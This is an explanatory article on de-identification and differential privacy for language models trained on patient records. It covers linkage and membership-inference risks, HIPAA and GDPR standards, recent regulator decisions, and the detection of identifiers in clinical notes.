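# De-identification and differential privacy for language models trained on patient records

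## How patient records expose people, in the data and through a trained model

De-identification and differential privacy are two ways to protect patients when hospitals and companies train language models on medical records. In de-identification, people or software remove or replace identifying details, such as names and addresses, before training starts. Differential privacy is applied during training and puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the finished model. The two methods guard against different harms, so a hospital that uses only one can leave its patients exposed to the harms that method doesn't address.

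A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a large body of text. When developers train one on patient records, a patient's details can leak from the developers' copy of the records or from the model itself, which may retain parts of those records.

### What a clinical note contains

Part of a medical record consists of fixed fields for diagnosis codes, prescriptions and test results. Much of the rest is clinical notes, the free text that clinicians write about a patient. They include progress notes and discharge summaries. A discharge summary records why the patient came into hospital, what happened there and what should happen next. In the fictional discharge summary below, identifiers are in bold, quasi-identifiers are in italics and medical content is in plain type.

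> **Ruth Calloway**, record no. **4471902**, **18 Alder Street**, *ZIP 02139*. *Female*, *born 14 March 1951*. Presented *3 February 2024* with breathlessness and swollen ankles. *72-year-old retired cello teacher*, living alone since *her husband died in the October ferry accident*. History of depression, takes sertraline. Heart failure with ejection fraction 35%. Lost 4 kg on intravenous furosemide. Discharged home *9 February* on furosemide 40 mg daily, continuing sertraline. Follow-up with **Dr Amos Field** in two weeks.

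An identifier, such as a name, street address or record number, points directly to a person. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* (Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues, 2010) also counts the names of relatives and clinicians as identifiers. A quasi-identifier does not single anyone out by itself but can do so in combination with others. For example, a record that describes a retired cello teacher widowed by a ferry accident probably fits only one woman, although either detail alone could fit several.

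These categories are less distinct than they look on the page. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note with the birth date and postcode blacked out that still describes the patient as pregnant and fond of dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman, probably living in an affluent neighbourhood. The pregnancy is medical content, which is the part of the note that researchers most want to keep.

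### Why developers train on notes, and in what stages

In mental health, pathology and imaging, some of the information researchers need is recorded only in free-text notes, not in coded fields, according to Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. The same notes also contain family circumstances, sexual orientation and other confidential details.

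There is good evidence that the notes help prediction. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a model that reads notes from the NYU Langone hospitals in New York and predicts outcomes such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days. Its AUROC, a measure of how well a test separates two groups (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 depending on the task. Four of the tasks included a comparison with conventional models that use coded fields, and NYUTron scored 0.05 to 0.15 higher on those.

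Training runs in stages. In *pretraining*, an untrained model learns by guessing words in unlabelled text. NYUTron, for example, filled in masked words in 7.25 million notes from 387,144 patients. *Fine-tuning* comes afterwards and uses labelled examples, such as discharge notes marked with whether the patient came back within 30 days. *Continued pretraining* fits between the two. A developer takes a general pretrained model and trains it further to guess words in clinical notes. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) describes this as a way of adapting a model to a specialised field.

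In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, on 378,035 notes that still contained identifiers, from 192 small family-medicine practices.

Lang1, a later family of models from the NYU group, gives the clearest evidence of how much each training stage contributes. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained it on web text mixed with 180 million notes from 11.7 million patients. Throughout pretraining, its predictions on hospital tasks stayed at or below chance. After fine-tuning, the version with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 0.04 to 0.07 AUROC. Much stronger general models now exist, so the margin may have shrunk.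 Jiang and colleagues favour the explanation that web text contains little about matters like readmission and insurance denial. That explanation would apply to newer models too.

The training stage matters for privacy because pretraining and continued pretraining train the model to produce the text of notes. A model that only answers yes or no about readmission doesn't write out notes, although its answers may still differ for patients whose records it was trained on. Repetition matters too, because clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, and language models are more likely to memorise text that recurs. The patients in the family-medicine notes had about 14 notes each on average, and a copied line about Ruth Calloway's depression could easily appear in most of hers.

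### MIMIC, the notes most researchers use

Few outsiders can work with records like NYU's. Jiang and colleagues point out that privacy concerns have confined the pretraining of most clinical models to a handful of public sources. The main source of patient notes among these is MIMIC, a family of de-identified datasets that the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston produces with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) trace MIMIC from a first collection of some 90 patients to MIMIC-III in 2015, with over 40,000, and then to MIMIC-IV. *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality* reports that version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV covers 364,627 patients seen between 2008 and 2022.

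The free text is released separately. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, along with 2.3 million radiology reports. Researchers must complete training and sign a data use agreement before downloading any of it. Software searched the notes for the 18 kinds of detail listed in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and replaced each one it found with three underscores. In Ruth Calloway's note, the name, record number, address and dates would become underscores. Occupation is not among the 18, so "retired cello teacher" would probably stay.

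Because MIMIC's records are already de-identified, a model trained only on them cannot reveal a patient's real name unless the de-identification software missed it. When researchers fail to extract names from such a model, that is weak evidence that a model trained on a hospital's raw notes would not reveal them.

### Three separate harms

Suppose Ruth's note is part of a training set. Someone who obtains a copy with her name removed might still work out that it is hers. This is *re-identification*, and it doesn't require a model. Someone with access only to the trained model might establish that her record was in the training data, which is *membership disclosure*. Or someone might give the model her name and get back what the record said, such as her depression, which is *content disclosure*. Each can happen without the others, and a defence against one may not protect against another.

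### Re-identification by linkage

The classic way to re-identify someone is a linkage attack, which matches a de-identified record to a named person by comparing it with another dataset. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed how easy this can be. For twenty dollars, she bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, postcode (ZIP code), birth date and sex. Hospital datasets circulating at the time left out names but often kept postcode, birth date and sex, so anyone with both datasets could link them using those fields.

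Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, used the Cambridge voter list to identify the records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in an insurance dataset covering about 135,000 state employees and their families. The data's owner believed the dataset was anonymous and had sold a copy to industry. Six people on the voter list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code.

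Weld's case was not unusual. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that sex, full birth date and five-digit ZIP code were likely to single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. The share fell to 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. In Cambridge, for example, five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birth dates give 365,000 possible combinations. The voter list had 54,805 people, so most of them had a combination to themselves.

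Sweeney's widely cited figure of 87% may be too high. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) redid the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle did not have enough detail about Sweeney's method to explain the gap, but suspected that it came from the 1990 data, whose full census tables could not be searched by ZIP code. The lower figure, still a majority of the population, is safer to quote because Golle published a method that others can repeat.

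Golle's more useful result is that far fewer people are unique when a data holder blurs the birth date. The share drops from 63% with the full date to 4.2% with only the month and year, and to 0.2% with only the year.

### k-anonymity

This kind of blurring is the idea behind k-anonymity, Sweeney's standard for releasing a table of records. A table is k-anonymous if each person in it shares their combination of quasi-identifier values with at least *k* − 1 others. The invented table below has five patients, with Ruth Calloway in the first row.

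| Row | Original sex, birth date, ZIP | Released sex, birth year, ZIP | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F, 14 March 1951, 02139 | F, 1951, 0213* | heart failure |
| 2 | F, 2 September 1951, 02138 | F, 1951, 0213* | hip fracture |
| 3 | M, 30 January 1964, 02141 | M, 1964, 0214* | depression |
| 4 | M, 20 May 1964, 02142 | M, 1964, 0214* | depression |
| 5 | M, 8 November 1964, 02141 | M, 1964, 0214* | depression |

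In the original column, every row is unique. In the released column, the two women match each other and so do the three men. The smallest group has two members, so *k* is 2. A neighbour who knows Ruth's birthday and ZIP code can now narrow her record down to two rows but cannot tell whether she has heart failure or a broken hip.

The men are worse off, because anyone who knows that a particular man born in 1964 is in the table learns that he has depression, even without knowing which row is his. k-anonymity hides which record belongs to a person, but it does not require the records in a group to differ in anything sensitive. In Sweeney's own example table, two women share all their quasi-identifiers and both have hypertension, so it has the same weakness.

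Notes raise a more basic difficulty because the definition assumes that the data holder can list the quasi-identifiers in advance, as Sweeney openly states. That is reasonable for a table with a dozen columns, but in free text almost any phrase can be a quasi-identifier. Ford and colleagues mention a patient living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, and another whose note gives the date of release from prison. There is no column for such details, and nobody can count how many other patients share them without reading every note.

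They also point out that an intruder must already know something about the patient, or find it elsewhere, and can use details like these on only one person at a time. Their review concludes that the risk is very low for de-identified text in a secure data environment, a controlled system where approved researchers work on the data. That conclusion depends on the system's controls as much as on de-identification, so it does not apply to notes that circulate freely.

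### What a trained model can give away

A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given record was in its training data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the standard method, which Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on their own data, so they know which records each model was trained on. They measure how confident the shadow models are on records inside and outside the training data, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. They then apply the classifier to the target model's outputs. The attack works best on a model that has overfitted, meaning it has learned its training examples too closely. Models trained on small hospital cohorts are prone to overfitting.

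Whether membership is worth hiding depends on who is in the training set. If it holds everyone a large hospital treated in ten years, an attacker who confirms that someone is in it learns only that the person was once a patient there. But for their experiment on family-medicine notes, Ronaghi and colleagues selected only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, from a list of six that includes depression, abortion and HIV. An attacker who confirms that someone belongs to that group learns that the person has had at least one of those six diagnoses.

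Content disclosure requires the model to produce the information itself. The notes that Ronaghi and colleagues used begin with the visit details, followed by the patient's complaint and its history. Someone who has seen an appointment reminder therefore knows roughly how the note begins and can prompt the model with that opening. The model may then copy the record word for word. It may also reveal a diagnosis in different words, or by naming a drug such as sertraline, which a search for copied text would miss. Much copied text, however, is harmless, because stock phrases like "negative for chest pain" appear in thousands of notes.

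A model can answer correctly about a patient without having memorised that patient's record. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model reconstructed records better as it received more context, both for patients in its training data and for patients outside it, because it had learned how illnesses usually unfold. A test for memorisation therefore needs a comparison group of patients from outside the training data.

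### What each protection changes

De-identification mainly protects against re-identification. It also makes content disclosure somewhat less harmful, since a model trained on text without the name Ruth Calloway cannot attach a diagnosis to it. But the model can still memorise the diagnosis, along with the cello and the ferry accident mentioned beside it. De-identification does very little against membership disclosure, because a cleaned note is still part of the training data.

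Differential privacy is applied to the model, usually by limiting how much each training example can change it and adding random noise. If the model would be nearly the same with or without Ruth's note, its behaviour cannot reveal much about whether the note was in the training data, and it is unlikely to reproduce a sentence that only her note contained. How well this protects Ruth depends on whether the limit applies to each note or to everything from one patient. For a patient with 14 notes, a limit on each note gives weaker protection.

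Differential privacy leaves the notes themselves unchanged. If a hospital uses no other protection, anyone who steals its training files can read Ruth's name at the top of the page. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from drawing ordinary medical conclusions. A competent model will suggest heart failure for a 72-year-old with swollen ankles who takes furosemide, whether or not it was trained on her record.

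## Choosing the legal standard the records and the model must meet

A developer needs to know which legal test the result must pass before anyone cleans a note or adds noise to training. In the United States, a hospital can pass by deleting a fixed list of details. In the European Union, the test is whether anyone could still identify the patient by realistic means. In 2026, two regulators fined companies in the same group after rejecting their argument that nobody could. Lawmakers wrote these tests with records in mind, and it is less settled how they apply to a model trained on those records. A developer whose notes pass may still have to show that the model passes.

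### Safe Harbor

HIPAA's Privacy Rule covers protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable health information that hospitals, insurers and their contractors hold in any form. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule and explains its de-identification provisions in *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). According to HHS, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts what a hospital does with its records once it has de-identified them. HIPAA therefore allows the hospital to train a model on them, or sell them to a company that will, without asking the patients.

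There are two routes to that position, and Safe Harbor is the simpler. The text of the rule, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names
- every geographic unit smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
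- every part of a date except the year, and any age over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Here is Ruth Calloway's note with the list applied literally.

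> [NAME], record no. [NUMBER], [ADDRESS], ZIP 021. Female, born 1951. Presented 2024 with breathlessness and swollen ankles. 72-year-old retired cello teacher, living alone since her husband died in the ferry accident. History of depression, takes sertraline. Heart failure with ejection fraction 35%. Lost 4 kg on intravenous furosemide. Discharged home on furosemide 40 mg daily, continuing sertraline. Follow-up with Dr Amos Field in two weeks.

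The list doesn't require removing Dr Field's name, because a patient's doctor is not a relative, employer or household member. However, Meystre and colleagues count clinicians' names as identifiers, and a cautious hospital would remove it. "October" must be removed because it is part of the date of a relative's death.

The ferry accident is a harder case. A lawyer could argue that being widowed by it is a "unique identifying characteristic", the last item on the list. The actual-knowledge condition might also apply. HHS guidance defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, according to a summary by JD Supra, a legal news service. If a privacy officer reads the note and remembers that the local paper named the dead, the hospital has that knowledge and cannot claim Safe Harbor. But the hospital probably doesn't have it if software processes half a million notes and nobody reads Ruth's.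 The condition therefore protects patients least in the large automated projects needed for language models.

A dataset does not qualify if it keeps part of a listed item, such as patients' initials or the last four digits of their social security numbers, according to JD Supra. The hospital may give each patient a code so that it can find the original record later, but it must not derive the code from information about the patient. Scrambling Ruth's record number with a mathematical function would break that condition, even if the output were unreadable.

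Safe Harbor appeals to hospitals because they can check a note against a list without hiring a statistician. With free text, though, software has to find the identifiers first, and it misses some. The rule requires the hospital to remove every listed identifier and sets no acceptable miss rate. Even if the software finds them all, the note still mentions the cello teacher. Researchers have since tested how often notes like this lead back to patients, and a later section describes their experiments.

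### Expert Determination

The second route replaces the list with a judgment about risk. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results.

HHS has declined to set a numerical threshold for a "very small" risk because the same dataset can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. It also does not require experts to hold a particular degree or certificate. If its Office for Civil Rights investigates, the office reviews the expert's training and experience and can ask to see the analysis. Some experts set expiry dates for their determinations because computers improve and new public datasets appear. HHS does not require this, and data already released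 do not automatically lose their de-identified status when a determination expires.

The guidance describes how an expert might assess the risk of a linkage attack. The expert considers whether each detail stays stable over time, whether it appears in a source with names, and how far it sets the patient apart. HHS estimates, for example, that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out only about 0.04% of US residents, far fewer than the full birth date and ZIP code do. The risk also depends on how easily someone can obtain the named source. At the time of the guidance, a voter list was free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same release could carry more risk in North Carolina.

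Applying these questions to Ruth's note gives a different result from applying the list. Her ejection fraction of 35% may be unusual, but it changes over time and no public register records it, so it can stay. Her birth date never changes and appears on voter lists, so the expert would reduce it to a year. The ferry accident is also a fixed fact, and newspapers probably printed her husband's name, so an expert would almost certainly delete it. The expert would also almost certainly change "cello teacher" to "teacher". HHS gives "President of the local university" as an example of a value that an expert might suppress because it is too distinctive. But if the recipient is a research team that has signed a contract and has no list of admissions with names, the expert might keep 3 February, which would be useful to researchers who study readmission.

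Expert Determination can therefore protect Ruth better than Safe Harbor and still leave a more useful note. The expert can also count identifiers that software misses as part of the risk. A weakness is that the determination depends on the expert's assumptions about who will receive the records, and the hospital chooses and usually pays the expert. HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk of identification and that its guidance on them lacks the force of law.

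Some hospitals take a lesser step and create a limited data set, removing 16 kinds of direct identifier but often keeping full dates, towns and ZIP codes, which the rules allow. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that forbids identifying or contacting patients, and can use the data only for research, public health or health care operations. The data set is still PHI. It would keep Ruth's full birth date, sex and ZIP code (02139), the same three fields Sweeney used to find Governor Weld.

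### Where differentially private training fits under HIPAA

Differential privacy (DP) leaves the notes unchanged, so it cannot help a hospital meet Safe Harbor. Under Expert Determination, if the hospital wants to release a model trained on its notes, an expert could cite the DP guarantee as part of the case that the model's users have a very small chance of learning about any one patient.

Neither route mentions DP, for two reasons. The government published the rule in December 2000, before Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006, and the second route names no technique, leaving the choice to the expert. HHS does describe three broad families of method as examples: suppressing values, generalising them, and perturbing them, which means replacing a value with a slightly different one. Perturbation is the most similar to DP, although it alters the records themselves.

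Under the rule, an expert must judge how likely a recipient is to identify a patient. The DP privacy budget, written (ε, δ), limits how much one item in the training data can change the model's behaviour, and no official table converts that limit into a likelihood of identification. An expert who relies on DP would therefore have to state which recipients will have access, what they already know and what the budget allows them to infer. The expert would also have to check whether the guarantee covers a single note or all of a patient's records. A determination about the model would not apply to the training files. If those files contain names, they are PHI, and the hospital needs a separate legal basis for using them.

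The de-identification section of the rule does not address trained models. However, PHI includes information in any form or medium, and a model that outputs that Ruth Calloway has depression when prompted with her name would be hard to distinguish from a medium that contains PHI. A cautious developer would treat a model trained on identifiable notes as PHI until an expert has documented that it is not.

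As of 16 July 2026, the text of these provisions had not changed since June 2013, according to the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The law blog Inside Privacy (2026) highlighted health privacy rules that the government planned for the rest of the year, none of which concerns de-identification. They included a final rule on care coordination and patients' access to their records, targeted for August, and a proposal on response times for access requests, targeted for November.

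### The European test

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The regulation has no equivalent of Safe Harbor. Data are anonymous, and outside its scope, only if nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. Under the recital that explains this test, that likelihood depends on objective factors such as the cost and time of identification and the technology available. The test covers means available to the organisation that holds the data and to other people, which is broader than HIPAA's "anticipated recipient".

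The regulation also distinguishes anonymisation from pseudonymisation. A hospital that replaces Ruth's name with a code, and keeps a key linking the two, has pseudonymised her record. For the hospital, the record is still personal data.

Regulators usually ask three questions from a 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The questions are whether someone can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something new about them. The Safe Harbor version of Ruth's note does badly on all three. The ferry accident and the cello isolate her, a newspaper report links the record to a name, and a reader then learns that she has depression. A US hospital with no actual knowledge of the problem could lawfully treat the note as de-identified, but a European hospital would be wrong to call it anonymous.

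How much residual risk the test tolerates is disputed. The 2014 opinion allows a fuller evaluation of identification risk when a dataset fails one of the three questions, but some regulators have come close to treating a single failure as conclusive. An earlier Italian decision on THIN, a medical database, drew criticism for this, and Trevisan & Cuonzo's *Did I Really Anonymize That Data?* (2023) called it controversial.

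### The SRB judgment and the proposals that followed

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether coded data are personal for everyone or only for those who can decode them. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question on 4 September 2025. The case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. The SRB replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor objected that the SRB had never told the shareholders and creditors about Deloitte.

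The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But the SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depends on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments.

The judgment could help a developer who receives coded notes from a hospital and cannot get the key. The hospital would still hold personal data and would still have to tell Ruth where her note was going. But the developer's position depends on what the notes contain. Someone could recognise a cello teacher widowed by a ferry accident without the key, so the judgment is much more useful for a table of blood pressures than for narrative text.

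In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. One of them would change the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for an organisation that lacks reasonable means to identify the person, even if someone else has such means. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to drop that amendment, arguing that it went further than the Court had. The existing definition applies unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments both agree to change it.

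The EDPB also committed to writing new guidelines on anonymisation to update the 2014 opinion. Its January 2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation treat coded data as personal even when someone else holds the key, but they predate the SRB judgment. The French regulator was still applying the 2014 opinion in May 2026, and the Italian regulator asked the same three questions in September. A developer should check the status of both the guidelines and the Omnibus before settling on a legal position, and would be unwise to rely on the proposed definition for now.

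### CNIL and the two French warehouses

IQVIA, an American health data company, was the first to test the SRB argument on patient records at scale. Its French subsidiary ran two databases, known as warehouses, to produce studies for itself and for drug companies. In May 2026 CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined the subsidiary €5 million (*Health data*, 2026).

The first warehouse, LRX, took data from about 14,000 pharmacies. It recorded each patient's year of birth, sex, general practitioner and prescriptions. The second, EMR, took more detailed data from several thousand doctors, with marital status, number of children, socioeconomic status, diagnoses, symptoms, allergies, weight, vaccinations, tests and sick leave. Neither held names, but each patient had a unique code.

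According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site that reported the full decision, software in each pharmacy hashed the patient's national health identifier, turning it into an unreadable string. One outside company hashed the result again, and a second transformed it once more before the data reached IQVIA's warehouse. In October 2025, a month after the SRB judgment, IQVIA argued that it could not identify anyone without impractical or unlawful means, so the data were anonymous and the GDPR did not apply.

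CNIL disagreed, citing the unique codes that let a reader follow one patient's care over time, the depth of the data, and the possibility of combining them with public information. According to PPC Land, the official leading the case demonstrated this last risk by searching open Facebook groups for people with rare diseases. In a group for spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic muscle disease, members had posted their names, treatment dates, places of care and prescriptions. These details were enough to isolate and identify a specific patient in LRX within minutes. CNIL added that one identifiable person is enough to make a whole database personal data.

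The SRB judgment did not help IQVIA because it had designed the process that produced the codes and controlled it from the pharmacy's computer onwards. CNIL did not accept that such a company was a mere recipient like Deloitte. It also noted that IQVIA had applied for permission to process personal data and had never questioned before the judgment whether the data were personal. In a pharmacy notice, IQVIA describes the LRX data as pseudonymised but also tells customers that the data cannot identify them.

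IQVIA was fined because it had broken the security conditions of its permits and because none of the four pharmacies that inspectors checked had told customers about the data transfer. The company argued that the data were anonymous, a defence that would have ended the whole case if it had succeeded.

*First Sanction Against a Health Data Warehouse Controller*, a note by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, quotes CNIL's conclusion that the coding reduced the risks of linking data to people without "eliminating them". Read literally, that requires zero risk, which is a stricter standard than "means reasonably likely to be used". But a Facebook search that takes minutes is a reasonably likely means on any reading, so CNIL did not have to decide what happens when identification takes a skilled person several weeks.

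### The Italian decision and its free-text fields

Four months later Italy's regulator, the Garante, reached the same conclusion about an IQVIA database there (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*, 2026). It fined IQVIA €7 million, according to the official summary, EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*. The database covered about a million patients of 800 family doctors. The records went back as far as 2001, according to imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026).

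The doctors supplied the data through an add-on to their practice software. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, explains that IQVIA commissioned the add-on and paid for the doctors' software subscriptions in return. The add-on stored every prescription for every enrolled patient under a code that never changed, alongside diagnoses, year of birth, sex and location.

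Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that IQVIA had commissioned two assessments that rated the re-identification risk as low. One used k-anonymity and gave a risk value of 3. The Garante objected that k-anonymity examines only some of the attributes and can leave a person exposed through the rest. Someone who shares a birth year and sex with many others may still have a unique sequence of prescriptions. IQVIA also had the assessments done within its own corporate group, which the Garante treated as a sign that the company was in charge of the data.

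For anyone training on clinical notes, the most instructive failure was in the free-text fields. Doctors had typed identifying details into them, the add-on did not filter them, and IQVIA had not checked what the add-on extracted. As a result, the database held names, tax codes, addresses or contact details for about 3,370 patients (roughly 0.3%), with health information attached for about 3,080 of them. The regulator cited these records against the company, even though a 99.7% success rate would look respectable in a research paper.

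The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days to find a proper legal basis for the database if it wants to keep using it. Alternatively, the doctors may anonymise the records independently of the company. In a statement in Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026), IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

A model developer who designs the extraction software, writes the cleaning rules and then receives the output will find it hard to claim the position of an outside recipient. A developer who wants to rely on the SRB judgment would do better to have the hospital clean the notes under its own control, and to have no access to the key or the original notes.

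### I-MED

Australia's privacy regulator examined a deal that involved model training more directly, and let it stand. In 2024 journalists reported that I-MED, the country's largest radiology provider, had given patients' scans to Annalise.ai to train diagnostic AI, without asking the patients. In 2025 the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, reported on its preliminary inquiries. It found that between 2020 and 2022 I-MED had passed on just under 30 million imaging studies, each covering one patient's session, together with the radiologists' written reports.

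Australian law protects information about a person who is "reasonably identifiable". The Commissioner concluded that I-MED had de-identified the data well enough that it no longer met that definition. I-MED had used text-recognition software to find identifying words, hashed the identifiers, shifted dates by random amounts and grouped unusual values into broad bands. It had also blacked out text at the edges of images, where scanners often print the patient's name. The contract forbade Annalise.ai to re-identify anyone. Some personal information remained in the data by mistake, but the Commissioner did not treat those errors as proof that the whole process had failed.

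The contrast with IQVIA comes partly from the facts and partly from the law. The CNIL official relied on treatment dates, and random date shifts and broad bands make it much harder to match a record to a Facebook post. The Commissioner also accepted a low remaining risk and gave weight to the contract and the secure storage, much as an American expert would, whereas CNIL held that a single identifiable patient was enough.

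The Australian finding is also the weaker precedent because it came from preliminary inquiries, which help the regulator decide whether to open a formal investigation. These inquiries relied largely on what the companies supplied. As far as the report shows, nobody tried to find a patient the way the French official did. The Commissioner closed the inquiries without ruling out future action. The report covers the data that I-MED handed over, but not whether a model trained on that data could reproduce any of it.

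### Whether the trained model is itself personal data

If a model trained on patient records is personal data, every hospital that installs it needs a legal basis for holding it, and patients may have rights over it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, but it still applies to any patient data that a hospital later feeds in.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a large language model stores personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that it does not, because training breaks text into fragments and turns them into numerical weights, and no individual weight relates to a person. The authority held that a model is not a store of records even though attackers can occasionally recover training text from it.

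The EDPB took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. It required regulators to examine each model trained on personal data instead of treating such models as anonymous by default. A model counts as anonymous if two risks both have an "insignificant" likelihood, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through ordinary queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

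The Opinion is more persuasive for clinical models. Hamburg is right that no weight in the model means "Ruth Calloway", but the same is true of a hashed health identifier, and the IQVIA cases depended on whether someone could trace the data to a person. If a model given the first line of Ruth's note produces the rest, the format in which it stored the note makes little difference to her. The Opinion is guidance to regulators, and a court could still disagree with it.

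The Opinion also indicates what a regulator would expect from a developer who claims that a model is anonymous. The developer should be able to show where the training notes came from, whether it needed all of them, and how well it cleaned them. Showing how well it cleaned them means measuring the rate of missed identifiers, including in the free-text sections that IQVIA never checked. For training, the Opinion names differential privacy as a technique that can reduce identifiability, along with methods that prevent overfitting, but it sets no required ε. A developer who cites DP should therefore state the privacy budget, say whether it protects a note or a patient, and explain why that protection is strong enough for the intended release.

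The rest is test results. The Opinion lists the attacks developers should consider, including membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat or reconstruct its training data. A later section explains how to run them. Regulators will want to know who ran the tests, when, how thoroughly and with what results. They may also ask how the amount of training data compares with the number of parameters, since a large model trained on few notes has more capacity to memorise them.

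The IQVIA decisions imply two further requirements, though neither decision was about a model. First, if one identifiable patient is enough to fail the legal standard, the developer can't rely on an average attack success rate. For a model trained on a million patients, a 0.1% success rate would mean that attacks succeed on a thousand of them. The developer should therefore separately test the patients most at risk, such as those with rare diseases or many notes. Second, the tests should use information an outsider could realistically find, because CNIL's evidence came from a public Facebook group rather than a specialist attack.

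Who can access the model also matters. The Opinion distinguishes a model that anyone can download from one that a limited group can reach through a controlled system. A hospital that keeps its model on its own servers, limits queries and records who makes them has fewer likely attackers to consider, but they still include its staff. CNIL gave the example of an employee who uses legitimate access to reconstruct a relative's treatment history. Someone who works at Ruth's hospital may well know her too, for example from taking cello lessons with her.

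| Standard | Test | Evidence it demands | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor (US records) | 18 kinds of identifier removed, and no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone | A check of the notes against the list | The hospital; HHS can investigate |
| HIPAA Expert Determination (US records, and arguably a model) | "Very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient; no official number | A documented risk analysis, which could include a DP guarantee | An expert whom the hospital appoints; HHS can ask for the analysis |
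| GDPR anonymity (EU records) | Nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used | Proof against singling out, linkage and inference, covering free text and public sources | The organisation in control of the data, then the national regulator and the courts |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 (models under the GDPR) | "Insignificant" likelihood of obtaining training patients' data by extraction or by queries | Records of data cleaning and training choices, plus results of attacks on the model | The developer, then the national regulator and the courts |
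| Australian Privacy Act (records) | The person is no longer reasonably identifiable | De-identification steps, contracts and access controls | The organisation, then the Information Commissioner and the courts |

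## Finding and replacing identifiers in notes, and what it costs in usefulness

Whichever legal standard applies, a developer has to know how well the hospital cleaned its notes. To clean them, software first detects the identifiers, often using several detectors whose findings the hospital combines. The software then replaces each identifier with a placeholder such as [NAME] or a surrogate, which is a realistic false value, and shifts the dates. Finally, people read a sample of the cleaned notes to look for identifiers the software missed.

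Detectors can miss identifiers or flag words that aren't identifiers. If a detector misses Ruth Calloway's name, the note still identifies her. If it mistakes "furosemide" for a surname, the note loses the name of a drug. Recall is the share of real identifiers that a detector finds, and precision is the share of flagged items that are identifiers.

### Detecting identifiers

The oldest detectors use rules and dictionaries. Rules match text shaped like a phone number or a date, and dictionaries list known names and places. A rule would easily find Ruth's street address. Her doctor's name, Amos Field, is harder to detect because a dictionary lookup can't distinguish the surname from the word in "visual field".

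Trained taggers are fairly small language models that learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. They then label each word of a new note, using its context. A large general language model doesn't need marked notes for training. It follows written instructions, perhaps with a few examples, and either lists the identifiers or rewrites the note without them. It can run on the hospital's own computers or on a company's servers.

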